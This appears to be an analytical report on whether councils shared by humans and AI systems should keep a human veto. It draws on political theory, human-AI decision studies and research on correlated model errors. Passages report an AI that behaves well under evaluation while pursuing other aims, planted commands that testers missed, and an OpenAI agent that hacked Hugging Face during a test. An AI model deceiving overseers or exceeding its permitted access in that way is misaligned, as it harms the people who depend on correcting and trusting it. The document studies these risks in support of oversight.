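It is uncertain whether any current AI system has interests of this kind. A model's statement that it wants something is weak evidence, because the model learned from text in which humans say such things. If some systems do have interests, giving each one a vote creates another problem. A digital mind can be copied in moments, so whoever controlled the copying would control the result. In the nine-seat council, one extra AI seat was enough to let the AI members pass decisions alone.

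Interests can also be protected without a vote. Children, for example, have guardians and courts but no seats in parliament. A defender of the argument can answer that the guardians and judges of AI systems would be human, and would be judging a dispute to which humans are a party. That is a fair point, but it gives no reason for an AI vote on a road or a pension scheme, because it applies only to decisions that affect the AI systems' own interests. And boards often ask members with a personal stake in a decision not to vote on it.

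### Unverified aims

The first argument for keeping the veto is that an AI member could appear to share the body's aims, then pursue different ones once its vote decided something important. Nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting or testing the system.

Rost cites work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on how such a mismatch could arise. Training may give a model a different objective from the one its developers intended, and the model may behave well during evaluation but differently in use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026. It said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.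 The warning applies more to future systems than to a modest model that votes on routine purchases.

AI systems have already broken rules without any sign of a hidden plan. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions an OpenAI agent that, during a test, hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. The agent was pursuing the goal its developers had assigned. A council would want to be able to stop that kind of conduct too.

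One objection is that nobody can verify a human director's aims either. But institutions can punish a dishonest director, and they have long experience of how people behave in office. Human directors also tend to have different faults from one another. If four AI members run on one model, all four may have the same hidden fault, and it may affect them all in the same vote.

A veto helps only if its holders notice that something is wrong. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers did not notice. Whether human overrides improve decisions is a separate empirical question. But even a veto that people use badly can still be better than none if the possible harm is large enough.

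### Errors that cannot be undone

The size of the possible harm matters because a body can correct only some mistakes. A veto gives people time to find a mistake before it becomes permanent, but it also delays good decisions and sometimes blocks them.

Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is a harmful mistake, *d* the chance that the humans catch such a mistake, and *L* the loss if they do not. Let *f* be the chance that they wrongly block a good proposal, *B* the benefit of a good proposal, and *c* the cost of the delay. On average, the veto is worth having when

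*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*.

Suppose 2% of proposals are mistakes, and the humans catch half of these but wrongly block 5% of good proposals. Suppose also that a good proposal is worth 100 units and that the delay from reviewing any proposal loses 1 unit. The veto then loses an average of 5.9 units per proposal, 4.9 from blocking good proposals and 1 from delay, so it is worth having only if a mistake would lose more than 590 units. If the body could repair a mistake at a loss of 100 units, the veto would do more harm than good. If the humans caught only one mistake in twenty, the loss from a mistake would have to exceed 5,900 units to justify the veto. These figures are invented, but they show why the same people might sensibly have a veto over closing a hospital but not over ordering stationery.

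Inaction can also have irreversible effects. If the humans block an evacuation before a flood, nobody can reverse the deaths. In the formula, such a case has a very large *B*, so a wrong veto does great harm. The argument therefore supports a human veto over irreversible actions, but not over every high-stakes action.

Giving up the veto can be irreversible. On a council with four human and five AI members, where a majority can change the rules, the humans cannot take their veto back unless an AI member votes for it. If none does, they need help from outside the council.

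### Self-government

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that AI members would gain a right to rule by deciding better than humans, even if everybody knew that they did. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but has no right to command it. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".

A related objection comes from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. The slave of a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. By this standard, a benevolent AI majority would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

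People already live under judges and central bankers whom no ordinary citizen can overrule, and most do not consider themselves slaves. But other people appoint those officials and can replace them or change the law they apply. A joint body without a human veto could resemble these institutions if a parliament appointed its members and could dissolve it, but not if the body chose its own successors.

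Joseph Raz offers the best philosophical case for accepting decisions that one can neither overrule nor understand. He sees authority as a service, which is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. Someone who wants to avoid poisoning can reasonably follow a food agency's rules without understanding the chemistry, if the agency has a good record. An AI member with a good record might earn authority in the same way.

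Raz limits this to matters where it is more important to be right than to decide for oneself. These include food safety but not the choice of a spouse. Rost adds that, for Raz, people must still be able to judge the authority's performance independently. A body that buys medicines could perhaps meet both conditions, but one that rewrites a constitution would have trouble meeting the first, since many people would rather live under a flawed constitution of their own than a better one imposed on them.

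In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) base their argument on consent rather than results. They argue that a system that allocates welfare or processes immigration claims exercises the power to rule, so the people it rules must authorise it through institutions that can also refuse it. They also argue that individuals keep a right to resist systems that intrude on their conscience, and that a credible threat of interference is enough to justify resistance. They take these principles from early modern Protestant political thought, which not every reader will accept as a foundation. Under these principles, a parliament could create a joint body by statute, provided that someone could still refuse it later.

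### Rost's six tests

Rost combines these theories into a framework for judging any proposal to let an AI system govern. Its central claim is that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. No theorist had to state this assumption, because it had always been true. Citizens need this similarity to follow the reasons for a law, to tell when interference is arbitrary, or to judge an authority's record.

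The framework has six dimensions, and a proposal is inadequate if it fails any one of them. Rost first applies each dimension to an existing institution whose experts know more than their overseers, but not vastly more.

| Dimension | Requirement | Existing institution | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The body has a defensible claim to rule | COMPAS, a secret risk score that American judges consult in sentencing | Wisconsin's Supreme Court let the score inform sentences, with warnings, but not determine them |
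| Accountability | The body is open, answers questions and faces sanctions | Central banks | Legislators can question and replace the leadership even where the bank's reasoning is unclear |
| Corrigibility | Identifiable humans can correct the body or shut it down | The Roman dictator | The six-month limit held while social pressure and real consequences supported it |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest the body's decisions | The European Commission | Parliament, courts and member states check it, but political opposition remains weak |
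| Subsidiarity | The body handles only what lower levels cannot | The EU's "yellow card", which lets national parliaments object to draft laws | Twelve parliaments objected to a draft in 2012; the Commission withdrew it but gave a different reason |
| Resilience | One failure does not bring down the whole system | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Reforms added safeguards, but the new Financial Stability Board cannot enforce its standards |

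Rost then applies the dimensions to an imagined system whose abilities far exceed those of any human or human institution. A constitution limits its authority to one area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Humans can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes the system tries to do its job, so the problems that follow do not come from hostile aims.

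Four dimensions fail structurally, meaning in any version of the arrangement, though Rost thinks better institutions might repair two of them. Relying on a single system threatens resilience because it creates a single point of failure, but several systems could check one another. The system's remit also tends to grow, because legislatures give it more tasks, crises create pressure for it to exceed its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are vague. Independent reviewers could enforce those boundaries.

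The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair, and Rost concludes that they need new theory. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow. Better tools could fix opacity but not incomprehensibility. Non-domination fails because the uncontrolled power comes from the gap in ability itself, so replacing officials or redesigning committees does not remove it. Accountability and corrigibility also fail at present, but Rost calls those failures contingent because technical progress might resolve them.

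Rost expects the system's decisions to be incomprehensible because its advantage comes from reasoning that humans cannot do. That does not quite follow, because a solution can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. For example, people can check the prime factors of a long number by multiplying them together. Similarly, a system might find a policy by methods nobody understands and still give reasons for it that people can assess. But few political decisions are as easy to check as a multiplication, so this only partly resolves the problem.

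In the framework's most original claim, Rost argues that safeguards which used to work separately would fail together, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on overseers being able to evaluate the system. When a central bank is unclear about its reasoning, legislators can still question its governor and choose the next one. But if overseers could no longer judge the bank's performance at all, its openness, its answers and the threat of dismissal would all stop working as safeguards.

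Three checks that each miss 20% of bad decisions would together miss only 0.8% if their failures were independent, but 20% if they always failed on the same decisions. Rost offers no measurements, and nobody knows how closely the failures would coincide in practice. Rost also considers only a single system and accepts that several systems with different objectives could change the analysis.

One objection is that the result is circular. The criteria come from democratic theory, which requires that citizens can understand and contest power, so a system defined as exceeding their understanding was bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria, whereas they would all fail a rigged test. The mixed results show that the criteria can distinguish between human institutions, but the objection is about a system that by definition lacks what the criteria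 require.

Rost's other reply is better. Rost accepts that the framework has democratic commitments and considers, for each failure, whether the fault lies in the proposal or in the theory. Anyone who holds these commitments then has reason to reject the arrangement or revise the theory. Someone who judges governments only by their results could still disagree, but they would need an independent way to measure those results. Rost points out that the system might be the only one able to tell whether the measure was sound.

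All of this applies to an arrangement in which humans keep a formal override. A body without one would do no better on the four structural dimensions, and its problem with corrigibility would no longer depend on the state of the technology. Technical progress cannot give humans the power to correct the body if the rules grant that power to no human institution. A parliament that could dissolve the body but not cancel its decisions would meet part of the requirement. If parliament could do neither, the body would fail Rost's test even if its AI members were no cleverer than its human ones.

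The four structural failures apply less well to a joint body whose AI members have more limited ability, because they depend on a very large gap in ability between the AI and human members. The number of AI members also matters. On the original nine-seat council, no proposal can pass without at least one human vote, so the public can ask a human member to explain every decision. With five AI members, a proposal could pass on AI votes alone, and there may be no human supporter to explain it.

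### Where laboratories and governments stand

OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government all say that humans should stay in control. Their statements are about AI systems in general, so applying them to a joint body takes some inference.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human ability, and relax those limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman also claim that even a perfectly aligned system (one with the aims its developers intended) might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, verifying a system's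 aims would not be enough to make a human veto effective. The proposal limits AI systems' abilities, not which offices they may hold. In Rost's terms, it would keep the gap in ability small enough for ordinary checks to work.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader statement on the same day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes his "core principle" that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that covers four things: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The first requires that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Read literally, this rules out a joint body over which humans have no power. It might permit one whose members cannot veto its decisions, as long as somebody else can intervene in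 time.

Donald Trump, the US president, has rejected international guardrails. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. This is a claim about which human should be in control, so it doesn't support having AI members that a president could not overrule. Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that month, which he called "morally binding" but which is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

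OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 adds the principle that a model should cooperate when humans monitor, correct or stop it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Spec also ranks the people who give a model instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

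On a board, this ranking could place managers' instructions above those of the directors who are supposed to supervise them, if the managers deployed the AI member as its developer and the directors were only its users. The AI member would then be easier for the managers to control and less useful as an independent check on them.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples because several considerations in each point to the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. A council votes on many questions because the considerations conflict.

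Anthropic's constitution gives human oversight very high priority during the current period of AI development. It allows Claude to disagree openly and to refuse to take part in something it judges wrong, but not to resist correction or shutdown by lying, sabotage or escape. An AI member that followed it could vote against all the humans on a council, but would still have to accept being switched off. Anthropic expects to let AI systems act independently in more situations as trust in them grows. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible.

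## Do humans and AI systems decide better together?

One argument for mixed bodies is that humans and AI systems have different strengths, so a group with both should decide better than a group of only one kind. Researchers have tested parts of this claim many times, but hardly ever on a joint body. In most of the experiments and field studies, an AI system advises one person, who decides alone and so holds a veto. The evidence on several AI members voting together consists of probability theory and tests of how often language models make the same mistakes.

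### People with AI advice, compared with either alone

Researchers call it augmentation when a person with an AI system does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair also does better than the AI system alone. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would need synergy to justify combining the two, since otherwise it could use whichever was more accurate alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (augmentation), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (no synergy).

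The losses came from decision tasks (−0.27), in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the pair did slightly better than either alone (+0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Drafting a proposal is a creation task and voting on it is a decision task, so these averages are more encouraging for humans and AI systems drafting together than for voting together.

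The result depended even more on whether the people or the AI system did better alone. Where people did better, the pair beat both by 0.46 on average. Where the AI system did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One team used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The AI system alone was right 73% of the time on both. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI system's.

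A human made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the averages measure how well people use advice. In a vote, by contrast, no member decides how much the other members' answers count.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system by itself, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. Newer models have therefore not brought synergy on average. This is not very surprising, because a better model also raises the standard that the pair has to beat. Synergy and the gain over people alone were both greater when the human and the AI system handled different parts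 of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

Trials with doctors follow the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so many of the physicians who had access evidently made little use of its better diagnostic ability. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians and a system built for collaboration, which compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they differed. Clinicians who used it averaged 82% or 85%, depending on who gave an opinion first, against 75% with conventional resources. The system alone scored 90%, though its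 lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. Better collaboration thus helped the doctors considerably, but the trial did not show that their involvement improved on the AI system's results. Written cases also give the AI system the same information as the doctor, who in a clinic could examine the patient.

### When people can override an algorithm

Field studies show how people use the power to overrule a machine. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 automatic warnings that American clinicians received while prescribing drugs. The clinicians overrode just over half of the warnings, and reviewers judged only about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

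*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to overrule the test more often made worse hires, who left their jobs sooner.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to striking events.

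People sometimes notice when a machine is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose risk tool displayed some incorrect scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information about each case, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands mostly lacked.

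A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that divided the work between AI and radiologists had a better overall result. An AI system sorted the X-ray images of about 40,000 women by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, two read the riskiest, and the radiologists decided whom to call back. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that 244 cancers were detected in this group, compared with 203 in a group of almost the same size whose images two radiologists had read in the usual way. The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial compared this arrangement only with human readers, so it shows augmentation but not whether there was synergy.

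These studies help assess a human veto by showing how often people catch harmful mistakes and how often they wrongly block good proposals. In routine prediction, most judges and managers lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching bad advice. This is a reason to limit individual overrides of routine decisions, or to allow them only for people with a good record. It is weaker evidence against a veto meant for rare disasters, because a study of average results can miss a single override that prevents one. The studies also concern one person overruling a machine, whereas a majority veto requires several people to agree, which should block fewer good proposals but also catch fewer bad ones.

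Most of these studies also score people by how well they predict something, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A council often has to choose between values, and this kind of scoring can count a disagreement about aims as an error. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined judges in Virginia who received a score for each offender's risk of reoffending. The judges systematically gave young offenders lighter sentences than the scores implied, although young people reoffend more. If the only aim was to predict reoffending, this was a mistake, and it helps explain why the scores did not clearly reduce reoffending. But courts have long treated young people more leniently because they consider them less to blame, and a measure of predictive accuracy cannot settle whether the judges were right to do so.

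### Condorcet's jury theorem

A joint body counts votes, and the classic argument for doing so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half. If the voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join, approaching certainty. With *p* = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

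The theorem needs independence because the gain comes from different people making different mistakes. If one voter in three is wrong, the other two can outvote them. If all three learned the same falsehood from the same textbook, they will all vote for it. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same from outside whether its members are all right or all wrong.

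A simple formula estimates how much independence a panel has lost. Let each vote have variance *v*, so that the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. If the votes have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always match, the variance grows to (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits this result to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). The *n* members are therefore worth about

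*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Four AI members with *r* = 0.6 are worth 4/2.8, or about 1.4. More seats would hardly help, because a panel is never worth more than 1/*r* independent voters, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows. At *r* = 0.6 that ceiling is about 1.7, even for a thousand members.

The formula measures how much information the votes contain, not how often the majority will be right. A large enough panel will reach the right answer if shared influences only add noise and most members still lean towards the truth on every question, but not if the members share a misconception. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the resulting limit for a simple model in which each vote depends on a hidden score. When each member is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6, the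 majority of even an infinitely large panel is wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for one member. Li and Hai measured an average correlation close to 0.6 between open-weight models from different families, but this is the correlation between hidden scores, not the *r* in the formula above.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it cannot be used as *r* = 0.6 in the formula. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

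*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) later measured *r* by having nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

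Human panels did better by this measure, with ten people equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the comparison is biased in their favor, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one that most of a hundred human annotators chose, so mistakes that most people share were not counted.

A council would most likely choose its AI members from the newest and strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three such models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two responses was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on one set of questions and 0.60 on another, which made the three together equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A council that chose its AI members from different companies would therefore gain less independence than it might expect.

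AI models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting, and most boards make decisions that depend on forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the average correlation between six models' errors was 0.42 for events from before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. The second figure is more relevant to boards, because their decisions depend on events that have not happened yet.

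Some pairs of models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Similarity evidently depends on the task and the measure, so a council would have to test candidate models on the kind of question it decides.

When members of a group make similar errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best member alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. A council can rarely pick the best model in advance, because few of its decisions have a known correct answer.

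### What human members can add

Human members may be valuable because they make different mistakes from AI systems, even if they make more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect among AI models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, because the two groups rarely erred on the same questions. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six strong models alone. But a panel of only the three best models reached 93.3%, so the added independence did not fully make up for the lower accuracy.

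The nine-seat council shows how much shared AI errors could matter. Suppose that on questions with a right answer, each of the five humans is right 70% of the time and each of the four AI members 90%, and that the humans err independently of one another and of the AI members. If the AI members also err independently, the council is right 98% of the time. If they run on one model and always err together, the council is right 91.5% of the time, barely better than a single AI member, because it can correct an AI error only when all five humans vote against it, which happens about 17% of the time. Five humans deciding alone would be right only 84% of the time.

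*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a procedure that resembles a small joint body. A human and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among two humans and one AI system. By the blocking test, the two humans can stop a decision only together. On existing sets of judgements, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

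Synergy requires a group to outperform its AI members as well as its human ones. If two humans who are each right 70% of the time and an AI system that is right 80% of the time decide by majority vote, and all err independently, the group is right 82.6% of the time and beats the AI system alone. If the AI system is right 90% of the time, the group is right only 86.8% of the time, so including the humans makes the result worse. Giving equal votes to members of unequal accuracy can therefore make decisions less accurate, although questions of value may have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

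### Do people defer to an AI colleague?

These calculations assume that the humans form their own views, but advice shifts people's views towards the adviser's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI system's estimate moved their own first estimate about halfway towards it. The effect was stronger under time pressure. But people may not treat an AI system very differently from a human expert. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that participants gave a weight of 0.55 to advice from either a human expert or a personal AI assistant, and 0.65 to advice from a company AI system, with wide margins of error.

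AI advice can also remove useful doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants with advice for accuracy raised their rate only to 7%, though it also made them more likely to override the advice. An abstention on the nine-seat council has the same effect as a no vote, so more proposals would pass if AI members made unsure humans confident enough to vote yes.

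People also defer on moral questions, which have no answer key. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that an AI system that gave reasons swayed people's moral decisions about as much as a group of humans did, while one that gave no reasons swayed them less. With the human group, over half of the answers people spoke aloud differed sharply from the ones they wrote down, compared with fewer than 3% with the AI systems. People may have gone along with the other humans partly to appear to agree, whereas the AI systems seem to have changed what they were willing to write in private. If so, a secret ballot would protect human members from pressure by other humans better than from an AI member's arguments.

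Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups with several AI participants. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, and each participant saw their partner's description. When one participant in eight was an AI agent, the group agreed more closely than an all-human one. When a third or half were AI agents, the group agreed less closely than the all-human one, and the humans moved towards the AI agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs. The AI agents had started out with similar descriptions and changed them less. The nine-seat council has four AI members, a proportion between a third and a half. But the study's participants had no interests at stake, and council members with a budget to defend may give way less easily.

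Speaking order matters a good deal when AI systems debate. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one debate for four rounds and then decide by majority vote. When the two sides started from different answers, the stronger model prevailed substantially more often if it spoke first. The group's final answers were also more accurate in that order. An early speaker can therefore help or harm the result, depending on whether it is right.

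The effect of order on people has been less clear. The 82% in *From Tool to Teammate* came from clinicians who gave their own opinion before hearing the AI system's, and the 85% from clinicians who heard the AI system first. The difference was not statistically significant, but in both versions the clinician and the AI system made separate assessments before the system combined them. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people who could first talk without an AI agent found it easier to bring out their own ideas. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends recording reviewers' judgements before they see one another's, and a council could write the same safeguard into its voting rules.

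### AI boards compared with human boards

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the business school INSEAD and Wharton's Mack Institute, describes the best-known test of AI in the boardroom. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots received the same business case and agenda. According to Stern, in *Aye robot your new colleagues might be more firmware than flesh*, each human board met for two hours, and independent human experts and AI assessors then rated every board on eight criteria, including decision quality, participation and the use of facts.

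The AI board scored well above the human boards on the quality of its decisions, its plans for carrying them out, its use of evidence and its inclusion of all directors. The human boards lost focus, kept returning to the same points and overlooked data. The experts found the AI board weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

No company carried out the decisions, so the ratings measure how well each board discussed a case and not whether its decisions worked. Some of the rating criteria also favour software, because chatbots can take turns in order and recall the whole file. AI assessors may prefer AI writing, and a single AI board cannot show how much the results would vary between boards. The AI directors had no shareholders to face or colleagues to offend, and such pressures explain some of what looks like poor discussion on a real board. No board in the experiment had both human and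 AI directors, so the result gives a company more reason to rehearse a decision with an AI board than to add an AI member to its own board.

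## What does the theory of checks and balances imply?

The experiments on mixed decision-making measure how often people and AI systems reach the right answer. Constitutional theory is instead about how to stop those who hold power from abusing it or taking more. Its usual solution is to divide power so that each holder can restrain the others. No known study has tested that solution on a body shared by humans and AI systems. The evidence comes from the theory and history of human governments, and from one simulation in which every participant was an AI agent.

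### Madison's argument

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 47* (1788) to help persuade New York to ratify the new US constitution, which critics said mixed the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts. He agreed that it is tyranny for the same people to hold all three powers, however many people they are and even if voters elected them. But he denied that the powers had to be wholly separate. The English king could veto laws but could not make them alone, and every state constitution Madison examined mixed the powers to some extent. He thought freedom was lost only when the same people held the whole of one power and the whole of another.

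By this standard, whether a joint body without a human veto is a tyranny depends largely on what other powers its members hold. Suppose the AI members can outvote the humans on a council that sets the rules for housing benefit. Power is still divided if human officials apply the rules and human judges hear the appeals. But if the same AI model writes the rules, applies them to each claimant and decides the appeals, power is not divided in practice, even if copies of the model work for three different public bodies.

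Madison had little faith in written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers" in *The Federalist 48* (1788), and he described two states where they had failed. Virginia's constitution required separate branches, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature decided cases that belonged to the courts and regularly directed the executive. The judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their posts, so they were unlikely to resist, and resistance would have failed because the legislature could turn any decision into a law that bound them. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution required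 to be fixed.

Madison argued that legislatures in particular overstepped because their powers were broad and hard to define, which let them hide encroachments inside complicated measures. A joint body with a vague remit, such as "the budget", would have the same opportunity, unlike one that decides only whether to halt a payment. Madison also noted that Pennsylvania's executive was a council instead of a single governor. He thought its members took more liberties because none of them answered individually for its decisions and each drew confidence from the others. A joint body is also a council, and its AI members bear no personal responsibility.

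Madison gives his remedy in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written. Each branch must have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing and paying the members of the others. Each branch also needs the constitutional means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use them. Madison argued that officials will defend the powers of their office if their own interests depend on it.

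### Does an AI member meet Madison's conditions?

An AI member's aims come from its training and instructions, which its developer and operator control. If the body supervises the organisation that operates the AI member, that member lacks a will of its own in Madison's sense. This is true of SKAI, which Samruk-Kazyna's management runs. An outside operator would make the AI member more independent of the other members, but not of the operator. A model that pursues aims nobody chose, because its training went wrong, literally has a will of its own. But Madison also wanted each branch to draw its authority from the people, and a training error does not give the model that authority.

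Madison made an exception for judges, allowing another branch to appoint them, because a judge who holds office permanently soon stops feeling dependent on whoever made the appointment. An AI member does not become independent in this way, because its operator can alter it at any time after it takes its seat. The body could require the operator to leave the model unchanged for a fixed term, but then nobody could repair any fault that appeared in that time.

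Madison also thought that if the legislature controlled judges' pay, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". An AI member draws no salary, but it needs servers, electricity and usually a contract, and whoever pays for these can stop paying.

The means of resistance are easier to supply because they depend on the voting rule. The five humans on the nine-seat council can resist only by voting together, and they lose that ability if an AI system takes over one of their seats. Madison held that each branch's defences must match the danger it faces, but the remaining four humans would have no defence inside the council, even if they still had every reason to protect their powers.

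Motive is the hardest condition to transfer to an AI system. A minister who lets parliament take over a department loses standing, staff and perhaps a salary, so the minister has a selfish reason to resist. As far as anyone knows, an AI member loses nothing comparable when its seat loses power. A developer could train a model to guard its seat, but a system that resists losing power is close to what safety researchers want to prevent. A model that followed Anthropic's constitution could still vote against an encroachment, but only because of its training. Madison designed his system to work when good character fails, but if an AI member's training fails, it may have no self-interest that would lead it to resist.

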